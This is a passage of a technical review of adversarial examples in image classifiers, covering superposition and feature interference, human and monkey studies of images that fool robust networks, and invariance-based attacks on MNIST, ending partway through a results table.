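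"Coarse" is a better description. Under an ℓ2 budget, a change of a given size uses the same amount of the budget at every frequency. But classes tend to differ more in coarse patterns, because those vary more from one photograph to another, so an attack can reverse the fine differences more easily. A strong fine pattern could still survive an attack, so robust features are coarse in typical photographs but not by definition.

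"Hard to change within this norm" is the most accurate of the three descriptions, and what is hard to change depends on the norm. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can barely change a small, high-contrast spot, while an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 could erase much of it. The choice of norm clearly affects results in the background tests but hardly affects them in Zhang and Zhu's shape tests, where the networks trained at 8/255 under ℓ∞ and at 12 under ℓ2 differ by less than two points on every measure in the table above.

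The effect of robust training on background sensitivity can depend on the dataset as well as the norm. Moayeri and colleagues compared how much accuracy networks lost when noise covered either the object or the background. ℓ2 training shifted sensitivity towards the background on both a ten-class dataset and the full 1,000 classes of ImageNet, while ℓ∞ training did so only on the ten-class dataset. Their tentative explanation is that ten classes have very different backgrounds, whereas among 1,000 classes a small change to the background is enough to suggest a different class. Background would then be a large-scale feature in the ten-class dataset and a small-scale one in ImageNet, and under their theory ℓ∞ training favours only large-scale features. The robust network that associated horses with blue sky fits this explanation, since it was trained under ℓ∞ to separate only two classes.

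The type of attack used in training also matters. Zhang and Zhu examined a network trained against small geometric distortions instead of changes to pixel values. It was no more robust to PGD than a standard network, and by their distance measure, its sensitivity maps were close to the standard network's and far from those of a PGD-trained network.

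## Overlapping features inside the network

Tests of shape, frequency and background change the photograph and record the classifier's output. Another explanation of adversarial examples starts with how a layer inside the network stores features.

### More features than dimensions

For each image, a layer outputs a list of numbers, its activations. Researchers who study the insides of networks often model this list, h, as a sum of features:

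$$h=\sum_i a_i f_i$$

In this model, a feature is a direction f_i in the space of activations, and a_i is the strength with which it is present in the image. Later layers can read off the strength of feature j by projecting h onto its direction. If all directions have length 1, the reading is

$$f_j\cdot h = a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(f_i\cdot f_j)$$

The second term is interference, the amount that other features add to the reading of feature j. It is zero if all the directions are perpendicular, but a layer with n numbers can have at most n perpendicular directions. Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so some directions must overlap. For example, the last layer of a ResNet-18 computes 1,000 ImageNet logits from 512 numbers.

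Overlap does little harm on ordinary images, because most features are absent from most of them. Suppose one feature's direction overlaps by 0.1 with the directions of 100 others. If three of the 100 are present at strength 1, they add 0.3 to the network's reading of that feature, and the network can learn to subtract 0.3. An attacker can instead raise all 100 features by 0.1 at once. Each adds 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, but together they add 1.0, as much as if the feature were present at strength 1. Subtracting 0.3 still leaves a false reading of 0.7. The next layer receives this false reading as input, and the attacker can exploit that layer's overlaps too.

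How much the attacker gains from the overlaps depends on the norm that limits the attack. Under an ℓ∞ budget that lets each feature change by at most 0.1, raising the target feature directly adds 0.1, and the overlaps add another 1.0. Under an ℓ2 budget that lets the squared changes sum to at most 1, raising the target feature alone adds 1.0, and the best mix of direct and indirect changes adds about 1.4 in total. A real attacker can change the features only by changing pixels, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but don't predict the size of its effect.

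The idea comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Nelson Elhage and colleagues. In their small artificial networks, vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how much of real networks' vulnerability this explains.

### Changing superposition in a toy model

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition may be the main cause. Their toy model squeezes 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then tries to restore them:

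$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and training minimises the squared difference between x and x′. The model can represent all 100 features only by letting their directions overlap, which helps only if the features are rarely present. Gorton and Lewis therefore controlled superposition through the data, training 30 models on inputs in which each feature was present between 10% and 100% of the time.

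They measured superposition as the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of hidden units. A represented feature has a direction of length about 1, so this is roughly the number of features per dimension. To measure vulnerability, they added a little random noise to each input and then took one gradient step, limiting the total change to 10% of the average input length. They recorded how much worse the reconstruction became.

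Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for one dip where the model stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Activating one feature of such a pair lowers the reading of the other, and ReLU sets the negative result to zero. Making features rarer also changes the attacked inputs, but Gorton and Lewis expect this to hide part of superposition's effect, because fewer active features leave the attacker fewer gradients to follow.

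They then trained models on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. At a given rarity, adversarial training lowered both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. In the two models they compared in detail, average interference between features was about twice as high in the non-robust model. Attacks on the non-robust model activated many interfering features at once, while attacks on the robust model activated about as few features as clean inputs did.

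Robust models were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition, so the amount of overlap alone does not determine vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of directions are easier to attack than others.

### Sparse autoencoders on robust networks

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so researchers cannot count them directly. They estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a small second network trained on the activations of one layer. It turns the activations into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, then rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of learned directions, one for each nonzero number. For a layer with 512 values, the list might have 4,096 entries, with only 16 active for any one input. Ideally, each entry corresponds to one feature.

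Gorton and Lewis trained such autoencoders on ImageNet ResNet-18s that others had adversarially trained with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. They allowed 8, 16 or 32 active entries. At each setting, the autoencoder rebuilt the activations more accurately the more robust the network was. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as less superposition. If a layer packs in more features, more of them are present in each image, and an autoencoder with a fixed number of active entries has to leave more out. (They give the widths of the four stages as 256 to 2,048 channels, which are those of a ResNet-50. A ResNet-18 has 64 to 512, so their description of the networks contains an error.)

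They also counted the active entries on unaltered and attacked images. In the last stage, an unaltered image activated 126 entries on average, an image attacked with one gradient step 128, and a PGD image 351. In the first layer, the counts were 36, 46 and 40. The large increase under PGD in the last stage would be expected if attacks work by activating many features at once. But an autoencoder may need many entries to describe any activation unlike those it was trained on.

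### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) ran a more detailed test in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, first released in October 2025 as *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Their artificial task has k classes. Each input contains evidence for only some of the classes, and the correct label is the class with the largest total evidence. The network must pass this evidence through a layer with fewer than k units. Because the labeling rule is known, they can recompute the true label after an attack and discard any attack that changes it.

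For this linear network, they derive the perturbation that best moves an input from class j to class k under an ℓ2 budget:

$$\delta\;\propto\;W_e^{\top}(w_k-w_j)$$

Here W_e maps the input to the narrow layer, and w_j and w_k are the directions the network uses to compute the evidence for classes j and k. The attack changes the evidence for each class in proportion to the overlap between that class's direction and w_k − w_j.

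Suppose three classes have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, −0.71) in two dimensions. The best attack to move an input from class 1 to class 2 lowers the evidence for class 1 by one part, raises the evidence for class 2 by one part, and lowers the evidence for class 3 by 1.41 parts. The largest change is to class 3, which is neither the source nor the target. If the third direction were (0.71, 0.71), the attack would not change the evidence for class 3.

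PGD perturbations matched the formula closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 units and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30, where a random direction scores 0. In a linear network, this match would be expected even without overlapping features, because the formula is the input gradient of the difference between two logits, which PGD follows by design. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Arora et al., 2026) also points out that the formula alone does not establish superposition as the source of the vulnerability.

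The experiments that varied the overlap are more informative. When the narrow layer had as many units as there were classes, the directions became perpendicular and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. With two units, robust accuracy fell from 75.8% for four classes to 11.1% for eight.

Results on the same task suggest why attacks transfer between networks. When the inputs were uncorrelated, networks trained from different random weights arranged their features differently, and an attack on one fooled another only 5% of the time. When certain classes occurred together in a fixed cyclic pattern, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% of attacks transferred. Some of the quirks that Crawford and colleagues found, which fool one network but not its retrained copies, could therefore be interference between features that each copy arranges differently, though no one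 has tested this directly.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained standard image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the logits. For each successful attack, they compared how much the perturbation pushed each uninvolved class with the push predicted from the overlaps. In one example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also raised the score for ship and lowered the score for horse, as predicted. The table gives their results for vision transformers on CIFAR-10. Overlap is the average absolute cosine between the directions of two classes, and robust accuracy is for PGD at 2/255.

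| Units in the narrow layer | Overlap | Correlation of predicted and actual push | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2 | 12.9 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1 | 13.8 |

The correlation is high when the layer is narrow, but this is partly because the logits can't vary independently. With two units, two numbers determine all ten logits, so any change that switches the classification from truck to car has to change the other logits in much the same way.

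The last column matters more because reducing the overlap to a fifth raised robust accuracy by only 2.3 points, while clean accuracy rose by more than 30. Stevinson and colleagues use this to argue that the vulnerability does not come from a general lack of capacity. It also means that overlap in this layer did not keep robust accuracy low. Overlap in earlier layers may have done so, but they did not manipulate it there. They claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

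### Less overlap or less information

Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they could not change superposition in a real network and measure the effect on its robustness. Instead, they changed the robustness of the ResNets and measured autoencoder error as a proxy for superposition. They write that they can't think of another change that would lower this error.

One plausible explanation is that robust networks encode less about the image. Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*, show mathematically that adversarial training acts like a penalty on how sharply a representation changes with the input, and that this reduces the information about the image that the classifier effectively uses. This seems to conflict with the finding that images can be rebuilt from a robust network's representation. Terzi and colleagues reply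 that the details are still present, but the classifier can't access them because the amount of noise that training produces in the weights would wipe them out.

If a robust network's activations vary mainly along 20 directions, an autoencoder with 32 active entries can reconstruct them almost perfectly, whatever the angles between the features. Lower error would then reflect simpler activations. Arora et al. similarly object that untested confounds limit what researchers can infer from the autoencoder measure about the number of features and their interference.

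Some evidence from a language model fits this reading. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, continued training GPT-2 Small with and without attacks on its input. An autoencoder rebuilt the robust version's activations with 2.65% less error. Measured without an autoencoder, the variance of the robust activations was also more concentrated in a few directions, increasingly so with stronger adversarial training. This supports the claim that robust activations are simpler, but such concentration would also lower autoencoder error without any change in overlap.

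Another team obtained a mixed result by counting features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, trained autoencoders on image classifiers and computed each entry's share p_i of the total activation. The effective number of features is then

$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

Two features with equal shares give a count of 2, while shares of 90% and 10% give a count of about 1.4. If superposition caused vulnerability in a simple way, adversarial training should always lower this count.

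Adversarial training raised the feature count to as much as twice its original value on tasks with two classes and lowered it by up to 60% on tasks with ten. In a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, it lowered the count by up to 50% in the early layers and raised it up to fourfold in the deep ones, but the increase in the deep layers disappeared in a version a quarter as wide. Bereska and colleagues conclude that robust networks add features when they have capacity to spare and drop them when they do not. If so, a small network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes should drop features, so their results and those of Gorton and Lewis may both be right. Bereska and colleagues' count also depends on the quality of the autoencoder, and they recommend using it only for comparisons.

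A toy experiment suggests that a network's features can overlap less because the network encodes fewer of them. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) used the model of Gorton and Lewis but multiplied 30 of the 100 features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of rarity tested, while the standard model dropped none at the two highest levels.

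The experiment's design makes this outcome likely. When each feature is present 10% of the time, the attack budget is about 0.9, more than four times the largest value a weak feature can take. The experiment therefore shows why a network would discard features that an attack can overwrite, and that discarding them leaves more room for the rest. It does not show whether features in photographs divide as clearly into those an attack can overwrite and those it cannot.

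### Overlap and non-robust features

Superposition could explain why attacks on standard networks look like noise. The attacker changes many otherwise unrelated features whose directions overlap with those of the target class's features, and the sum of their faint patterns has no recognisable content. If adversarial training reduces the overlaps, the attacker gains little this way and has to activate the target class's own features. That takes a larger change, which resembles part of an object in that class, such as a muzzle or a wheel. Gorton and Lewis explicitly argue that superposition explains the noise-like attacks. The explanation for robust networks follows from their argument, but nobody has traced a class-like change on a robust image classifier to reduced interference.

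Ilyas and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to faint patterns in the data that really do predict the target class. Under superposition, the patterns in the perturbation need not predict that class, because they only have to overlap with features that do. Whether a feature is fragile then depends on what else the network stores. Stevinson and colleagues note that the same feature could be robust in a network that keeps it perpendicular to the directions that decide the class, and fragile in one that does not.

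The relabelling experiment, in which networks learned real classes from perturbed images with wrong labels, is easier to explain with predictive patterns in the data than with overlapping features. Gorton and Lewis reply that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features. A new network could learn the real classes from these combinations only if its features overlap in much the same way as the attacked network's. This is possible, since Stevinson and colleagues found similar overlaps between classes in networks trained on the same photographs from different random weights.

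The two accounts make different predictions for a network with enough room to keep all its features perpendicular. If overlap causes the vulnerability, the network should be robust after ordinary training, whereas if the data contain predictive but fragile patterns, it should learn them and remain vulnerable. The nearest existing test is widening the last layer in the CIFAR-10 transformers. The models remained vulnerable, but the change removed overlap from only one layer. Both accounts could also be true, since fragile patterns may be among the many features that compete for space in a standard network. In that case, adversarial training would both remove a source of vulnerability and free up space.

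## How people classify images that fool robust networks

Most of the evidence that attacks on robust networks add visible parts of another class to an image comes from researchers judging their own images by eye. Several teams have asked other people to classify attacked images, and others have used robust networks to change the activity of neurons in monkeys. These experiments also test the assumption behind robustness benchmarks that no change within the attack budget alters an image's true class.

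### CIFAR-10 images that defeat the leading network

Bartoldson and colleagues tested this assumption on their own network, the current leader on CIFAR-10. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, it fails on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, including about 630 that it misclassifies without any attack. Three people classified the attacked versions of all 2,629 images in batches of 100 over several days. They chose one of the ten classes for each image and rated their confidence as low or high, then did the same for the unaltered version. GPT-4, a language model that can also process images, classified the attacked versions as a fourth rater.

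On average, the people gave the original label to about 64% of the attacked images, and GPT-4 gave it to 44%. Some of these correct answers must have been lucky guesses, so Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid only if at least two of the four raters gave the original label or one person gave it with high confidence. They called the remaining 727 images, 7.3% of the test set, invalid.

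On 39% of the invalid images, or about 280, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. Bartoldson and colleagues call these images deceptive. In their published examples, the attack had added attributes of birds, deer or dogs to the original photographs. The other invalid images are ambiguous and show no clearly recognisable object.

The deceptive images are direct evidence that a robust network and people can respond to the same small change, but these images make up only about one in nine of the network's failures. In 72% of the failures, raters could still recognise the original class, so the network responded to something that mattered much less to the raters.

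To estimate human accuracy over the whole test set, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would be right on all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly under attack. The table gives the resulting percentages.

| Accuracy on attacked images | All 10,000 images | Without the 727 invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 73.71 | 79.49 |
| Average person (estimate) | 90.46 | 96.46 |

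These figures imply that the average person was right on about 83% of the 1,902 valid images and 14% of the invalid ones, compared with 10% for random guessing.

### How firm the human estimate is

All three raters belonged to the research team. They knew CIFAR-10 well and knew that every image had fooled the network, so outsiders might answer differently. Three raters are also too few to estimate how much answers vary from person to person.

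The number of invalid images depends on the rule and the size of the panel. Another rater could make an invalid image valid but not the reverse, so a larger panel using the same rule would find no more invalid images. Leaving out GPT-4 would give at least 727. But the rule is lenient, because it accepts an image as valid when one person confidently gives the original label, even if the other two confidently see something else.

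Some images were probably unclear before the attack. Bartoldson and colleagues report that people's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the unaltered versions. The average person misclassified about 950 of the attacked images and between 300 and 400 of the unaltered ones, depending on whether the 25% is a relative drop or a drop in percentage points. The attack therefore accounts for roughly six of the 9.5 points by which estimated human accuracy falls short of 100%.

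The 90.46% estimate is an upper limit because it assumes that people would classify the other 7,371 images correctly. If they misclassified 2% of them, the estimate would fall to 89.0%. The attack also targeted the network, so Bartoldson and colleagues say the figure shows how often the correct class is still visible, not how well people would withstand an attack aimed at them. They published some of the images as an online quiz so that outsiders could contribute to the estimate.

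### The ceiling predicted by scaling laws

Bartoldson and colleagues ran the human study because their training experiments pointed to a limit on robust accuracy well below 100%. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, for how the loss falls as networks and datasets grow. For synthetic images of perfect quality, one of these formulas is

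$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

Here L is the TRADES loss on test images, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. E is the loss that remains however large the network and the dataset become. The fit gave A = 6.69, B = 9.89, α = 0.24, β = 0.23 and E = 0.48. Because the exponents are so small, halving the first term takes about 18 times as many weights, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images.

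A straight-line fit estimates accuracy under attack as about 1.26 − 0.75L, where L is the loss. At L = 0.48, accuracy is 89.8%, less than a percentage point below the human estimate. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that training a network to human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for their record network. They attribute the ceiling on accuracy to invalid images, which a network can classify "correctly" only by chance.

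The close match between human accuracy and the predicted ceiling is partly luck. A second fitted formula gives E = 0.52, which puts the ceiling at about 86.8%. Both formulas extrapolate a long way, from networks with at most around 75% robust accuracy and from good but imperfect synthetic images. The accuracies in the fit also come from a PGD attack that tends to leave accuracy about one point higher than AutoAttack does. And the ceiling is for networks facing attacks built against themselves, while the people saw attacks built against a network, not against people.

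### Changing people's answers with robust networks

Attacks on larger pictures also change the answers of outside participants. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used PGD to alter ImageNet photographs and asked 119 people, recruited online, to classify them. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, then chose among nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. The attacks targeted four ResNet-50 networks, one standard and three adversarially trained with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10.

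The study focused on attack budgets of up to 30. A budget of 30, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image, changes each pixel value by about 20/255. The team estimated that people still recognise objects after random changes of that size. Two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130 on the same scale as the budget.

In the untargeted test, the attack only had to move the network away from the correct category. At a budget of 30, attacks on the network trained at 3 led people to choose a different category about 90% of the time. Random guessing among nine categories would give a different category 89% of the time, so people had practically stopped recognising the original one. Attacks on the standard network hardly affected people's choices, and attacks on the networks trained at 1 and 10 had less effect than those on the network trained at 3. It typically took a perturbation about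 twice as large to disrupt people as much as a second robust network trained from different random weights.

In the targeted test, each attack aimed at one chosen wrong category. At a budget of 30, attacks that used the networks trained at 3 or 10 led people to pick that category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Attacks on the standard network had no targeted effect, and neither did blending the picture with a photograph of the target category within the same budget. The method does not depend on starting from an ImageNet photograph, since it succeeded 55% of the time on arbitrary pictures from the internet and 70% of the time on images of pure noise. Attacks that used networks trained under an ℓ∞ budget were much less effective.

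With a budget of 30, the original category may no longer be the right answer. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, point out that with an ℓ2 budget above about 20, an attacker can fool people by pasting in a small object. Photographs are typically 130 apart, so replacing a 50 by 50 pixel patch of one with part of another uses a budget of about 29. Gaziv and colleagues instead used a comparison that blends two whole pictures, which spreads the budget thinly across the image and does not test the effect of pasting in an object.

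The smaller budgets are therefore better evidence that attacks on robust networks find unusually efficient changes. At a budget of 9, people chose the target category 10% of the time when the attack used the network trained at a budget of 3. A pasted patch with a budget of 9 would be only about 15 pixels wide.

Gaziv and colleagues describe their results as a weakness in human vision, in which a small change to an image's pixels can change the category people see. Another reading is that some of the changed images really do show the other category. The viewing-time results fit this reading, because mistakes caused by haste should become rarer with more time, but showing the images for anywhere between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

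### Brief viewing and subtle bias

Earlier experiments had fooled people with images made to attack standard networks, but only in limited conditions. Elsayed and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, attacked a group of non-robust networks and tested people on a choice between three classes. According to Guo and colleagues, the ℓ∞ budget was 32/255, which allows an ℓ2 change of up to 48.7. The attacks caused more errors when people saw the pictures only briefly, but Bartoldson and colleagues note that they generally did not reduce accuracy when people had enough time. Attacks on robust networks had a larger effect on people with a smaller budget and no time pressure.

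Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) reported in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that people are somewhat sensitive to subtle perturbations. A slight bias in people's judgments shows that they register something in the perturbation, but it is much weaker evidence than a changed answer because the picture can still clearly belong to its original class.

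Even when an attack changes the answers of both a robust network and people, the two may classify other images differently. Reznik and colleagues point out that attacks can transfer between networks and people that match only partly, and they found that networks agreed poorly with people on controversial stimuli, which are images designed to make two networks disagree.

### Steering neurons in monkey visual cortex

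The inferior temporal (IT) cortex is the last stage of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects, and Guo and colleagues compare it loosely to the layer just before a network's logits. In an earlier study, Yuan, Xiao and Livingstone designed adversarial images for monkeys' face-selective neurons. According to Guo and colleagues, they used a standard network and ℓ2 changes of 21 to 43, which people can plainly see.

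Guo and colleagues tested much smaller changes on 21 recording sites in one monkey. Each site picks up the activity of several nearby neurons. Nobody can compute the gradient of a real neuron, so they attacked a model instead. They took a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 2 and fitted an extra layer to predict the activity of each site. They then used PGD to search for small image changes that would alter the predicted activity as much as possible. They showed the monkey the resulting images, refitted the model to the recorded responses, and built new attacks the next day. At a budget of 1, the effect on the neurons grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth.

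To compare neurons with artificial units, Guo and colleagues divided each change in response by the normal spread of responses to different photographs. Units in a standard ResNet-50 were about ten times as sensitive as the IT sites. Units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the sites. The true sensitivity of the neurons may be higher than measured, because the attacks on them were designed using an imperfect model.

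Small changes could also make a site respond more strongly to pictures from another category than to those from its preferred one. Guo and colleagues took pictures from the category that a site responded to least and applied changes with an ℓ2 size of 10. The average response was 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the site's preferred category, even though the altered pictures usually didn't look like that category. In a separate test, 50 people could not detect changes of size 1. Their accuracy was 51%, and guessing would give 50%.

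Guo and colleagues suggest two reasons why perception seems stable even though the neurons behind it are so sensitive. Primate object recognition may be less robust than people assume, or the brain may correct errors in individual neurons when it combines many of them. The 2023 experiments of Gaziv and colleagues support the first explanation for larger image changes, but the second may still hold for changes that people cannot see.

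In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) tried to raise the activity of chosen sites in the inferior temporal cortex without disturbing others nearby. They ran six experiments on three monkeys, fitting a robust ResNet-50 overnight to the responses of about ten sites. In one group of seven sites, they raised three target sites by 5.4, 3.8 and 3.5 standard deviations, compared with a normal range that spans about four. In four experiments whose goals combined several sites, the intended change averaged 2.7 standard deviations, about 2.6 times as large as the unintended changes. The image perturbations were nearly invisible on inspection, but the team did not test whether they altered what the monkeys perceived.

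The model predicted more precise control than the experiments achieved, and the fitting step causes part of this shortfall. When Gaziv and colleagues replaced the monkey with a simulated one made from units of the same network, precision was still five times lower than predicted, even with a fitting set as large as ImageNet. The shortfall alone therefore doesn't mean that the cortex uses different features from the network.

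Unlike that study, *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a standard network, a ResNet-50, with its robust counterpart. The two networks predicted IT responses to natural images about equally well, but images built with the robust network controlled the neurons substantially better, changing their firing rates precisely and predictably. Reznik and colleagues cite a 2026 paper from the same group as further evidence that adversarially trained networks give stronger control. *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (Wang, 2025) reports that adversarially trained versions of both a ResNet and a vision transformer gave the intended control and more shape-like images.

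The same difference appears in models of the human brain. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) gives examples in which tiny perturbations sharply shift a standard network's predictions for brain regions that respond to faces, places and bodies.

Two networks can therefore match the brain equally well on ordinary photographs and still differ in which small changes affect them. The attacks reveal this difference, and on present evidence the robust networks are closer to the brain. But the neural results are little help in judging whether robust networks use features that people would recognise, because many of the effective changes are almost invisible.

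### When a successful attack has changed the class

Benchmarks score every attacked image against its original label, so they mark the network wrong on the 280 or so deceptive CIFAR-10 images even though it gives the same answer as most of the people who classified them. Counting those answers as correct would raise the network's score from 73.7% to about 76.5%. The 440 or so ambiguous images have no clear answer, so a failure on one of them is weak evidence about the network.

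Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the 727 invalid images from the benchmark, which raises their network's score to 79.49%. The network had failed on all of them, and removing any other 727 failures would have given the same score. The size of the correction therefore depends entirely on how many of the network's failures the raters judge invalid.

AutoAttack builds new images for each network it tests, so a list of invalid images made for one network cannot be reused for another. Standard networks fail at 8/255 on images that people still classify easily, so nearly all of those failures are real errors. The images that fool more robust networks look more like other classes, so a larger share of those failures is probably invalid. If so, robust accuracy understates progress most at the top of the leaderboard, where neighbouring networks are often less than three points apart. A fair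 comparison would require either people to check the attacked images for every network or an attack that only produces images that keep their class. Bartoldson and colleagues call for research on such attacks.

The problem is probably smaller on ImageNet at the usual budget of 4/255, which allows an ℓ2 change of at most about 6. The targeted attacks of Gaziv and colleagues needed an ℓ2 budget of 9 before people chose the target category 10% of the time. But their networks were less robust than the best current ones, and untargeted attacks may need smaller changes.

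Adversarial training can produce invalid images too. In an example from Bartoldson and colleagues, the ten-step attack used in training makes a photograph of a horse look like a dog, or like something between the two. The label is still "horse", so the network learns to give that answer even when the picture has begun to show a different animal.

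## Changes of class that robust networks ignore

If adversarial training teaches a network to keep a label that no longer fits, an attacker can change what a picture shows without changing the network's answer. These reverse attacks reveal patterns that the network ignores, whereas ordinary attacks reveal patterns that it responds to.

### Two kinds of adversarial example

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define both kinds with a labelling oracle O, which stands for human judgment. O(x) is the class that people see in image x, or ⊥ if they see none. Let f be a network that classifies x correctly, and let x* be an altered image within the budget, so that ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε. An ordinary adversarial example, which they call sensitivity-based, satisfies

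$$f(x^*)\neq f(x)$$

An invariance-based adversarial example satisfies

$$f(x^*)=f(x),\qquad O(x^*)\neq O(x),\qquad O(x^*)\neq\bot$$

The ordinary definition assumes that people see the same class in x and x*. If this holds for every change within the budget, no invariance-based example can exist within that budget.

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) introduced the idea without limiting the size of the change. They built an invertible network, which turns an image into an equally long list of numbers and can also run backwards. It classifies images using only 1,000 of these numbers, its ImageNet logits. The researchers combined the logits of one photograph with the unused numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting images looked like the second photograph, but the network gave them exactly the same 1,000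 probabilities as the first. The network was about as accurate as a ResNet-18, and a gradient search found similar images for an ordinary ResNet-152.

These networks were excessively invariant without adversarial training, so adversarial training can't be the only cause. Jacobsen and colleagues blame the cross-entropy loss, which rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using everything in the image that is relevant to the class.

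If the size of the change is not limited, the same image can be both kinds of adversarial example. If a network classifies a picture of a dog as a goose, the picture may be a sensitivity-based example for a nearby dog photograph and an invariance-based example for a distant goose photograph. Tramèr and colleagues therefore count only changes within a size limit.

### A budget larger than the distance to another class

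Suppose an ℓ∞ change of 0.35 to a handwritten 3, with pixel values between 0 and 1, makes people read it as a 5. A network that labels the image a 3 under every change up to 0.4 will also label that 5 a 3. The network would still get a perfect score for this digit on a robustness benchmark.

A budget of 0.3 would avoid this error. But many changes between 0.3 and 0.4 leave the 3 legible, and a network trained at 0.3 may fail on those. No single budget prevents both errors, because some changes that alter the class have the same norm as some that don't.

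A distance without this problem would place every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task. With it, a classifier would need only one labelled example per class, because the nearest example to any image would always have the right class.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of this work, gives an artificial case in which each kind of attack finds errors that the other misses. The task is to tell apart points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier measures each point's distance from the centre but ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates. It is almost 100% accurate on ordinary test points.

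Suppose a point on the inner sphere has zeros in the ignored coordinates. Adding a length of √(1.3² − 1²), or about 0.83, in those coordinates moves it to the outer sphere without changing the classifier's answer. An attacker can also start with a point on the outer sphere, then shrink its visible coordinates and enlarge its ignored ones so that it stays on that sphere. The radius computed from the visible coordinates shrinks until the classifier assigns the point to the inner sphere. Ordinary attacks on points from the inner sphere find no errors, and neither do invariance attacks on points from the outer sphere.

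### Handwritten digits that change class

Tramèr and colleagues tested real networks on MNIST, a dataset of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They chose it because it was the only image dataset on which networks had become robust to large changes.

The automatic attack does not use the network. For each test digit, it takes training digits of other classes, rotates, shifts, shears and resizes them slightly, and looks for the closest match. Under an ℓ∞ budget, it chooses a promising target class, such as 7 or 4 for a 1, and changes each pixel's value towards that of the matching digit by at most the budget.

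Another version of the attack limits the number of changed pixels (the ℓ0 norm). It groups the pixels that differ strongly into clusters and tries every combination of clusters. It then uses an image generator to rate which result looks most like a real digit of the new class. To turn an 8 into a 3, for example, the attack found three clusters and needed to change only one. Successful attacks changed 26 of the 784 pixels on average.

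One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people then classified the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones. The table gives the percentage of altered digits for which at least 70% of the people agreed on a new class.

| Budget | Automatic attack | Altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | 21 | 26 |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | 37 | 88 |
| ℓ0 | 55 | – |

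At a perturbation size of 0.4, a person using an image editor could change the class of almost nine in ten digits, so robustness to every change of that size is usually the wrong goal. The automatic attack changes the class of less than half as many, so it greatly underestimates how often such a change is possible.

The next table compares four networks. Robust accuracy is the usual measure, scored against the original labels. Agreement covers only the images from the automatic attack that people saw as a new class, and is the percentage of them that the network also put in that class. The Binary-ABS network is a defence that reduces pixels to black or white.

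| Network | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ 0.3 | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ 0.4 | Agreement, ℓ∞ 0.3 | Agreement, ℓ∞ 0.4 | Agreement, ℓ0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
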